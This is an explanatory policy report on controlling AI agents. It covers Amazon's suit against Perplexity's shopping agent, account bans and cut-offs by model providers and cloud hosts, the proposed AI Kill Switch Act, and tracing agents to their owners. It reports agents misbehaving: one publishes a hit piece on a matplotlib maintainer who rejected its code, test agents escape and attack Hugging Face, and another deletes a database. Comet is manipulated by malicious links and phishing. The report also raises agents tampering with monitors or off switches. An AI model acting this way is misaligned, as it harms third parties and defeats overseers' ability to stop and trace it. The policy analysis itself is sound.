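The Assistant is more active than BrandTotal's extension, as Smith recognised. Its function for the user is closer to that of Power's software, which also acted on a site for users who had consented. The clearest difference from Power is whose computer sent the requests.

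That difference could affect how companies build agents. OpenAI's Operator, for example, used a browser that ran on OpenAI's servers, so a website would have received its requests from OpenAI. A shopper might notice no difference between Operator and Comet, but a site would have a stronger hacking claim against OpenAI. Developers now have a legal reason to run the browser on the customer's computer, even if that makes the agent no safer for the site.

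### The claims Amazon has left

The August decision concerned a temporary order, so the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. He also did not decide what would happen if Perplexity controlled the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers. A more independent agent, or one whose developer contacts the site directly, could therefore change the result. Smith added that Amazon remained free to regulate its store through its terms of service.

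On August 18 Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. Amazon argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents may enter their sites, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10.

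Amazon returned to the district court on September 21 with an amended complaint, which Constantin reports relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its servers contradicted. The panel had relied heavily on the finding that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. If Amazon could disprove that, its hacking claim would look much more like Facebook's.

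To win a contract claim against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that the two companies had a contract. Perplexity may have accepted Amazon's terms when it managed its own accounts for "Buy with Pro", but a court would have to decide whether those terms also covered what Comet later did in other people's accounts.

Amazon could instead argue that Perplexity induced customers to break their contracts with Amazon. California law allows such a claim against an outsider who knows about a contract and deliberately gets someone to breach it. Perplexity could hardly deny knowing about Amazon's terms after receiving Kaba's letter. It could still argue that customers chose to use the Assistant for their own reasons, and Amazon would have to prove that the breaches cost it money.

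Trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property, looks less promising. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), a former Intel employee sent thousands of critical emails to the company's staff. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor slowed them down. A shopping agent that loads the same pages as a human customer probably doesn't damage or slow a website's computers either.

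These claims suit a commercial dispute better because they avoid the question of who "accessed" the store and don't threaten shoppers with prosecution. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argued that the CFAA was never designed for breaches of contract, even if Perplexity had behaved badly.

### Security and the choice of tools

Amazon has a reasonable security argument for wanting to know when software is operating a customer's account. Kaba's letter cited reports that a malicious link could make Comet steal data. In another report, Comet opened an obvious phishing email, visited the fraudulent website and asked its user for her bank login. A store could require a human to confirm an agent's unusual orders, or block a particular agent after researchers find a flaw in it, but only if it can distinguish the agent from Chrome.

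Amazon also says agents make shopping worse. Kaba wrote that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option and did not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that shopping agents should respect a store's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's.

The panel found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Perplexity said it had addressed the risks and the expert could not fully reproduce them. Customers had chosen to use the Assistant and might well blame it, rather than Amazon, for a bad purchase.

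The EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported Perplexity in the appeal. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed jointly with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, urged the judges to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. Their side argues that people should be able to choose the software they use to visit a website. Many already use programs that fill in forms, read pages aloud or hide advertisements, and do not ask each site for permission. If a site could turn its objection into a hacking claim, it could veto any tool that cost it money.

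Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it is also a competitor. A power to exclude other companies' agents would let it decide which rival agents its customers could use. Smith thought the injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

Amazon's security concerns are a better reason to require agents to identify themselves than to let Amazon exclude them. But Amazon could easily block any agent that identifies itself, which gives Perplexity a reason not to identify its own. A new law could require agents to identify themselves while limiting a dominant store's freedom to refuse them, a compromise that neither the CFAA nor Amazon's terms can produce.

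### Detection and bans

A website can enforce its terms only against agents it detects. Amazon says its first block on Comet lasted less than a day. It says Muse does not identify itself either, but Amazon found a way to stop it. A widely used agent is probably easier to recognise, because thousands of visits follow the same patterns or come from the same company's computers. An agent that one person runs in an ordinary browser over a home connection is much harder to distinguish from its owner. Technical identifiers would help if developers agreed to use them.

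Stricter filters also flag more people by mistake. A site that looks for unusually fast clicking or odd cursor movements will flag some people who use keyboard shortcuts or software for disabled users. They may have to solve a puzzle or call customer service, and some will shop elsewhere.

Once a site has detected an agent, it can refuse the agent's requests or penalize the customer's account. Suspending the account mainly harms the customer. The water filter shopper could lose her order history, her subscriptions and access to digital goods she had paid for, while the company that sold her the agent would lose very little. She may not know that the agent hid that it was an agent. If a store banned many such customers, others might stop using the agent, which would eventually put pressure on its maker, but few stores would want to lose so many paying customers.

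Blocking an agent while leaving the user's account open is easier for everyone than closing the account, and Amazon did this when shoppers sent Muse, Meta's shopping agent, to its site. Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

A person whose account is banned can often return with a new email address, and an agent can read many pages without any account. Hacking law does little to protect those pages. In hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that the CFAA probably does not prohibit collecting information that a website shows to everyone, even after the site has objected.

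Amazon knew Meta was behind Muse, so it asked Meta to remove its store from the assistant, and began blocking after Meta declined. Meta also has a reputation to protect and can pay damages. If someone at home assembles a shopping agent from open-source parts, a store has no such company to ask or sue. It has only an account, the name on that account and any clues in the agent's behaviour.

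## What can model providers and cloud hosts do by cutting off access?

A model provider can stop an agent within seconds by refusing its requests, and a cloud host can stop one by shutting down the server it runs on. But someone first has to notice what the agent is doing, and a banned owner can often return with a new account, a stolen API key or another company's model. If the agent runs an open-weight model on its owner's computer, neither company can cut it off.

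### How an agent reaches its model

Most agents are fairly small programs that run on a laptop or a rented server and use a model over the internet to decide what to do next. To get access to a model, a developer opens an account with a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, adds a payment card and creates an API key, a secret string of characters much like the token in the PocketOS case.

The program sends the key with every request, along with the task, a record of the steps so far and a list of the tools it can use. The provider checks the key, runs the model, charges the account and sends back the next step, such as searching a store for a water filter. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the record and sends another request.

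A long job can take hundreds of requests. If the provider cancels the key, the next request returns an error instead of an instruction, and the agent stops partway through the job, perhaps after paying for a flight but before booking the hotel. Cancelling the key also doesn't undo anything the agent has already done. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so no provider could have cut it off in time.

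When a model provider cuts off an agent's access, the agent's program and files stay on the owner's computer, and its logins to email, stores and other services still work. The record of its past steps is usually there too, so the owner can often give that record to another provider's model and continue from the same point.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes operations built to survive interruptions. One hacking group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each new session could continue from the last. The developers of a platform for biology researchers set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Anthropic's model, Claude, would refuse.

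A Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps divided its work among several providers from the start. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 invented characters on the apps chatted with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the characters' messages, while other companies' models suggested replies for paid human workers and produced pictures. Anthropic could cut off the studio's access to Claude, but it had no control over the apps, the servers or the other models, so it shared its findings with other AI companies, Apple and Google.

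| What a company cuts off | What stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| One API key | Every program that uses that key | The customer's other keys; the agent's files and logins |
| The customer's account with a model provider | Everything the customer runs on that provider's models | The files and logins; accounts with other providers |
| A rented server | The agent's program and anything else on that server | Backups elsewhere; the account with the model provider |
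| The download page of an open-weight model | New downloads from that page | Every copy that someone has already downloaded |

### What the ban figures show

Anthropic can warn, suspend or ban customers who break its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on which countries it serves. It revised the usage policy in 2025, partly because of agents, and explicitly banned breaking into computer networks. OpenAI's policies also forbid malicious hacking. Customers must follow these rules whether they type each request themselves or leave the work to an agent.

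Anthropic bans accounts on a scale no court could match. It reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026). That was up from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026).

The totals are much less informative about agents, because Anthropic does not break them down by reason or say how many of the accounts ran agents. Some customers may have been banned only for logging in from a country Anthropic does not serve. A single reseller can also open thousands of accounts, so the totals don't show how many people were banned. The nearly eightfold rise in six months could therefore come from more fraud, better detection, more customers or a mixture of these, and it doesn't show how much misuse Anthropic missed.

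Customers appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of appeals but 0.4% of bans. The true rate of mistakes could be higher, because a wrongly banned customer may move to a competitor instead of appealing. Anthropic also decides the appeals itself. A mistaken ban can be expensive for a company that sells an agent, because all its customers lose the service at once.

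Case reports cover fewer accounts in more detail. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence operations. These reports can show who used a model and for what, but the company chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable ones.

### Stolen keys and new accounts

An API key identifies an account, and the provider cannot tell from the key alone who is using it. A thief can therefore run an agent at the account holder's expense and under their name. Anthropic describes criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a political hacking campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

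Three weeks is a long time for an agent. In another attack, the same loose group of criminals went from a single stolen login to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Cancelling a stolen key also interrupts the honest customer's software until she installs a new key.

Banned customers can come back too. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology platform in May 2026, but the operator had access again within days. Within weeks he was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

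The best figures on this problem come from a dispute between AI companies. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often do it with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. The company attributed them to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

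Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

The bans did not end the copying. Anthropic's September report describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, and gives numbers of accounts for four of them:

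| Developer, according to Anthropic | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two groups | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Over 23 million, May to July |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 in 20 days, March and April |
| Zhipu | 273 in one ten-day campaign | Over 3.4 million in 17 days, June and July |

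When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of use. Zhipu's 273 accounts handled about 770,000 exchanges in ten days, far more than Anthropic counted from Xiaomi's 1,500.

Anthropic competes with these developers and wants the United States to restrict their access to chips, so it has a reason to present the copying as large and deliberate. Its attributions also rest mostly on records that outsiders cannot check. But the finding that bans failed to keep customers out is easier to believe, because it is embarrassing for Anthropic.

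Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and ban those accounts together. It can also require suspicious customers to verify their identity, but this doesn't help if they can pass the check with someone else's documents.

### When the developer has no key to cancel

An agent that runs on an open-weight model sends no requests to the developer, and the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

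The developer also loses control over the model's safeguards. The safety group SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.ai). The model refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

A ban from a closed model limits a user less when the open-weight alternatives are better. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the scores of earlier closed ones. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

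The gap is wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models. Benchmark scores do not measure how reliably an agent finishes a long job, so the practical gap could be larger or smaller. Still, these estimates suggest that a ban sets a hacker back by months at most, and the open-weight models he can still use keep improving.

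Anthropic says Moonshot trained its models partly on Claude's answers, which it obtained through fraudulent accounts. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much this helped its model Kimi. But if it helped at all, Anthropic's failure to enforce its bans contributed to a model that nobody can now withdraw.

Companies can sometimes cut off an agent even when it uses an open-weight model. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people pay another company to run the model and connect to it with an API key. That company can cancel the key, just as Anthropic can. Owners can avoid depending on any provider or host by running a smaller model themselves, but it will lag behind the best models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year or less.

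Honest businesses have good reasons to want this independence, because it lets them keep their data private and prevents a provider from changing the model or taking it away. In June 2026, Anthropic halted access to its most powerful model after the US government barred all non-US users from the company's most advanced models (Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026)). A European company running an open-weight model on its own servers would have kept its access.

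### What a cloud host can do

If an agent runs on a rented server, the host can switch off the server, disconnect it from the internet or preserve its disk as evidence. The host can do this whichever model the agent uses, even an open-weight one. In the cases Anthropic describes, one criminal used ten servers rented from Amazon to search for exposed passwords, and the dating apps ran partly on Google Cloud.

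Hosts' standard terms usually let them suspend a customer whose servers threaten other people, but finding that customer is harder. A host can see who pays for a server, how hard the server is working and where its traffic goes, but it normally does not read what the customer's programs are doing. A server running an agent that breaks into companies' computers may look much like one running an agent that tests software, so the host will often learn of the problem only when a victim or a model provider complains.

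Switching off a server can also harm people who had nothing to do with the agent. If Railway had suspended the whole PocketOS account after noticing a dangerous agent, the car rental firms would have lost access to their bookings during the suspension. A host that can isolate one program will do less damage, as long as the agent has not already copied itself or its passwords to another machine.

The owner can move to another host if she has a backup. Whether the new host recognises her depends on how well it checks its customers' identities. If she runs the agent at home, no host is involved, so someone would have to persuade her to turn off her computer or get a court order to seize it.

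### When the provider runs the agents itself

Cutting off access normally works because one company can stop another's agent. The provider loses a customer's fees but has little reason to protect the customer's project. When a provider runs agents for its own research, it has to interrupt its own work to stop them, and its staff may believe the work is important or the problem is under control. OpenAI's staff made that kind of judgement in June 2026 when they let a hacking test continue after an alert, about two weeks before agents in such tests attacked Hugging Face.

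The provider may also have no customer account to suspend when the agents are its own. These agents can run on internal systems with permissions that no outsider has, and the people monitoring them may report to the people who need the results. If the agents can alter those systems, they might be able to interfere with the monitoring or the off switch.

Outsiders have few ways to step in. A cloud host could cut off the provider's servers, but this might also stop the model for millions of paying customers, and the host would lose one of its largest accounts. A victim that notices the agents can block them from its own systems. Only a government could realistically order the provider to stop, and it would need a law that applies.

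### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require a kill switch. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) argues that nothing requires developers to keep a working way to intervene. It adds that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models over their hacking abilities.

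The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that offers others a system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year. The company would have to be able to stop the model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely.

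A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The term includes an AI system that sabotages a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.

After such an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, from suspending some accounts to shutting the system down. It would first have to consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

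Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million. That larger sum is about two weeks' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, but only about nine hours' revenue for one that earns $20 billion, which might prefer to pay. The department could then ask the attorney general to seek a court order.

The bill's definitions leave out much of what happened in July. The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and it deals with systems that a company offers to others. The July attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. Lieu's office nevertheless says the bill addresses the problems the incident caused. A lawyer could argue that the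 test stopped being "structured" when the agents escaped, but Congress could settle the point by covering any agent that gets out of a test.

The revenue threshold creates another gap. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so a company could argue that the bill does not yet cover its newest and most capable system. Homeland Security could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do every year. Open-weight models would be harder to bring under the bill. The department could order a large hosting company to stop running one, but the order would not affect copies on other people's machines.

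The main objection to the bill concerns competitiveness. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions on AI could make the United States less competitive, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). This is a weak argument against requiring an off switch, because large providers already cancel keys and suspend accounts every day.

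A stronger argument against giving the government power over the switch is that foreign customers may not want to build a business on a model that Washington can turn off. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch" before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). If those customers moved to Chinese open-weight models, American authorities would have less control over the customers' agents. But the government has already restricted models under export law, so rejecting the bill would not remove the worry. Clear conditions for a shutdown, with a right to appeal, might reassure some customers.

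In late November 2026, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats in the next Congress, wants the current Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in January.

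## How is an agent's action traced to a person?

Investigators trace an AI agent's action to a person through company records of who opened the account the agent used, which network it connected from and who paid for it. The trail can end at an email address, a deleted program or the wrong household. Engineers have designed signed credentials that would show who authorised an agent, but no general US law requires agents to carry them, and owners who want to stay hidden won't use them voluntarily.

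An agent is easy to trace when it is trying to get something for a named person. Yao (2026) recounts in *Acting with AI* how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. The organisers knew whom to ask for the money and threatened to bar him when he said he could not pay. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The water filter shopper is just as easy to find because she has to give the store a delivery address, which an agent that hacks or harasses people doesn't need to do.

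### Thin identity

Arbel and colleagues put identification before any question of fault. They call the link between an AI system's action and the human behind it "thin identity."

In their example, set in 2030, a homeowner lets his Claude app speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7 and works with a group of small open-weight Qwen agents, which probe the router and nearby networks. Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission.

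The Qwen agents, which no longer exist, had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service that also uses AI. An agent identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it.

The network records in this story are enough to lead the FBI to the right house, but investigators can't trace the action any further. The copies of Claude start out identical, so a log entry that names only the model does not show which copy acted or on whose instructions. Nobody can examine the deleted agents, and each vendor has only part of the record. Any program can identify itself as Claude, so the build number is not evidence of who ran it.

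The homeowner may have been careless, or he may be a victim himself. In one version that Arbel and colleagues consider, a stranger has set GPT-7 to take over home networks, and his Qwen agents trick a Claude agent into helping. A claim for a defective product would require less tracing, because the contractor would have to identify only the maker and not the user, but in this story the maker is uncertain too.

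Honest people also have a reason to avoid being traceable. Anyone who builds or uses an agent could be sued over it, so Arbel and colleagues expect people to prefer, other things being equal, that its actions are hard to connect to them. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing someone's identity or setting up a shell company. But a user who keeps no logs loses the evidence that could clear her. Arbel and colleagues propose tying agents to human owners through a new kind of company, and they think the law would have to make people use it.

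### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python. Willison (2026) reports that in February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small improvement to the code for a task labeled "Good first issue". Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project had reserved the task for beginners and requires a human to take part in new contributions. He rejected the code, and the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then published a 1,100-word post attacking him by name.

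Using GitHub's public records and a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him, Shambaugh found that the agent's account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours in. The regular activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show who owned the software. Shambaugh also looked at the times of day when the account was active, but the pattern probably reflected the American users the agent was replying to.

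He asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if necessary. He proposed that the owner send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove control of the account without revealing a name.

After leaving the agent running for six days, someone came forward anonymously and showed control of its blog by posting a statement there. According to Shambaugh, the operator described the project as a "social experiment". The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

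Shambaugh could not verify this account. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had only pretended to be an agent. These are one victim's estimates, though he gives detailed reasons for them. In court, an operator who ordered a false attack is much easier to hold liable than one who failed to supervise the agent.

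Shambaugh also found clues to the operator's location and background, but kept them private because he thought a witch hunt would do no good. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. The public never learned who had run the agent.

### Following the records

A lawsuit might have got further. In an American court, Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed "John Doe" for defamation and asked the judge to let him subpoena companies that might know the name. Many courts first require a claimant to try to notify the anonymous speaker and to show some evidence that the claim has merit. The search would then go from one company to the next:

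1. GitHub would have the account's email address, the times of its logins and the network address, or IP address, behind each one. The email address may be all it knows about the human responsible for a machine account.
2. The email company might have a phone number, a second email address and its own login records.
3. Each IP address belongs to an internet provider, a cloud host or another organisation. An internet provider can often look up which subscriber was using an address at a given moment. Several customers may share one address, so it needs the exact time, and the answer identifies a household or an office rather than a person.
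4. If the address belongs to a rented server, the cloud host can look up who rented it and where that customer logged in from.
5. The host and the model providers would know which card paid the bills. The bank that issued the card has normally checked its customer's identity, so it may be the first company in the search with a reliable legal name.

Any one of several obstacles can stop the search. A VPN may hide the operator's IP address and keep no logs, and payment records for a stolen card lead to another victim instead of the operator. No general US law requires companies to keep connection records, so some may delete the evidence while the court considers the first request. A foreign company may ignore the subpoena. Federal law generally prevents an email company from giving a private claimant the contents of a customer's messages, although the company can hand over account details.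 Police can get more with a warrant, but they need evidence of a crime.

Knowing the operator's name would not show whether they were at fault. Yao proposes that courts rely mainly on a log of the person's instructions and the agent's actions to find where the agent departed from the authorised task. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun published a file describing its personality, but not a full log of its activity. The model providers may each have had part of that log, but Shambaugh would first have had to find out which providers they were.

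### Moltbook's 17,000 owners

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went viral in late January 2026 and claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, and people could post while posing as agents. A Tsinghua University study cited by Shambaugh estimated that 54% of the activity came from humans posing as agents, though it is unclear how many of them were only prompting an agent.

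Even the figure of 17,000 may not be an accurate count of people. According to the site's homepage instructions, which Willison reproduced, an agent signed up and sent its owner a link, and the owner then posted a tweet to verify ownership. A tweet proves control of a Twitter account, and one person can have several. Some of the 1.5 million agents may also have no owner who completed this process.

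The database also exposed the agents' API tokens. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anyone with a token could act as that agent, and Wiz found that outsiders could also rewrite existing posts. A post under an agent's name therefore did not prove that the agent or its owner had written it. Moltbook fixed the database within hours of Wiz's first report on January 31, but an owner accused over a post from before the fix could still plausibly blame a stranger.

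### Identifiers and signed permission

Tracing would be easier if agents carried reliable identification from the start. Arbel and colleagues cite *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), in which Alan Chan and co-authors propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as one particular chat session, its own identifier. It would work like an aircraft registration number, which identifies one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about that type of aircraft. Someone dealing with an agent could look up its safety certificates or past incidents, and an investigator would know whom to contact. In the home-network story, each of the seventeen copies of Claude could have had its own identifier.

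An identifier can show which agent is acting without showing what its user allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and co-authors, proposes recording that permission in a system of three digital credentials. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and the third, the delegation token, links the two and lists what the agent may do. The system builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, two standards that already let people log in to one service through another and give programs limited access to their accounts.

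The tokens rely on digital signatures. The signer's software uses her secret key to compute a code from the text of the permission. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If someone changes even one character of the text, the check fails.

Suppose the water filter shopper had signed a permission for one filter, at no more than $40, valid until Friday. The store's computer could have checked the permission and refused an order for six filters at $190. If the store had accepted the order anyway, it would have had a much weaker claim to the money, because it could no longer say it never saw her limit.

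The signature proves that someone with her secret key approved that text. It doesn't prove that she used the key herself, since a thief could have copied it, or that the name on the credential is real. The name is only as reliable as the issuing company's checks, and a company that asks only for an email address can issue a valid credential to a false name. The signature also doesn't prove that the agent did a good job, since a $38 filter for the wrong refrigerator would satisfy every condition she had signed.

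Credentials also help only where someone asks for them. The contractor's network in the story accepted a default password, so an agent could have got in without showing identification. Websites could start refusing agents without credentials, but an operator like MJ Rathbun's could avoid the check by having the agent pose as a person.

### NIST's project and the bills in Congress

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, is studying how companies could use such methods. Its cybersecurity centre began with a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They ask how to link an agent to a particular user, how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and how to tie an action to a human's approval so that the human cannot later deny having approved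 it.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In a post based on the comments, NIST concluded that many of the difficulties had troubled identity systems for decades. PocketOS's forgotten token supports that view, because an ordinary program could have misused it too.

For now, the project will not help much with strangers' agents. Booth and colleagues limit the first stage to agents inside businesses, where the owner can see and control them, and leave out "external agents from untrusted sources". This is a sensible start, since a company can require credentials from its own software, but it excludes the cases where tracing is hardest. NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October, and NIST's cybersecurity centre was still collecting comments in mid-November.

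The US government has a similar problem with its own AI agents. Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

In September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct NIST to write standards for finding, verifying and controlling agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), an organisation that followed the standards would keep a continuous inventory of the agents on its systems, verify who built and operates each one without relying on the vendor's word, and be able to withdraw an agent's access at any time.

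NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Supporters include GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell services related to internet domain names. Infoblox praised the bill for promoting standards built on the domain name system, so its interest is commercial as well as security-related.

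The bill would be most useful to a company that finds an unfamiliar agent on its network and needs to know which employee or supplier installed it. It would be less useful to the victim of an outside attack. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken in because OpenAI told it. An inventory of Hugging Face's own agents would not have listed OpenAI's.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed a broader bill, which also deals with the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. A draft summary from his office (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents, which would have guaranteed access to certain large platforms if they acted in their users' interests and made clear to websites that they had valid authorisation. Honest developers would then have a reason to identify their agents, because those agents would get access instead of being blocked,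 but someone running an agent to harass people would have no reason to register it.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

An operator who rents a server under a false name can run an agent there with almost any model. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks verify theirs. The department proposed one in January 2024. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and verify the customer's identity. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

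The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the reports on AI training, but his own 2021 order still supported the identity checks. The rule still appears to be a proposal, so US hosts are largely free to decide how carefully to check a customer.

A final rule would make anonymous hosting harder but not impossible. An operator who can now rent a server with an email address and a working card might need a convincing false identity, or someone willing to rent the server for him. But the proposal is aimed at foreigners, so a customer who passed as American would avoid most of its requirements. Customers could also move to hosts in other countries. And if MJ Rathbun's virtual machine ran on its owner's computer, no cloud host was in a position to check the owner's identity.

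### Privacy and anonymous speech

Many people have good reasons to hide their names online. An employee may be reporting a crime at work, or a woman may be avoiding a violent former husband. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets because the Constitution protects anonymous political speech. A person who uses an agent to research an illness or publish a complaint may also want to stay anonymous. If every agent carried its user's name, websites could combine their records into a detailed history of the user's life.

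Collecting names also creates a store of personal data that can be stolen. Moltbook asked for little information about its users, but its open database still exposed 35,000 email addresses. A registry that linked millions of agents to passports would be a far more valuable target.

Shambaugh replies that agents let an anonymous person do more harm. A human with a grudge could have written the post about him, but would have struggled to write a thousand like it in a week. Shambaugh argues that one person with a hundred agents could research and defame thousands of people, and nobody could find out who was responsible. He wants rules that make agents traceable to their owners, and a requirement that platforms enforce those rules.

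An agent can be traced to its owner without making the owner's name public. The agent could show websites a number, as a car shows a licence plate, while a separate company kept the owner's name and released it only under a court order. Courts could apply the test they already use for anonymous speakers, under which Shambaugh would first have to show that his claim had merit. Chan and co-authors also think identifiers are most justified for agents that can have a large effect, for example by moving money or contacting real people. An agent that only reads public pages could then stay anonymous.

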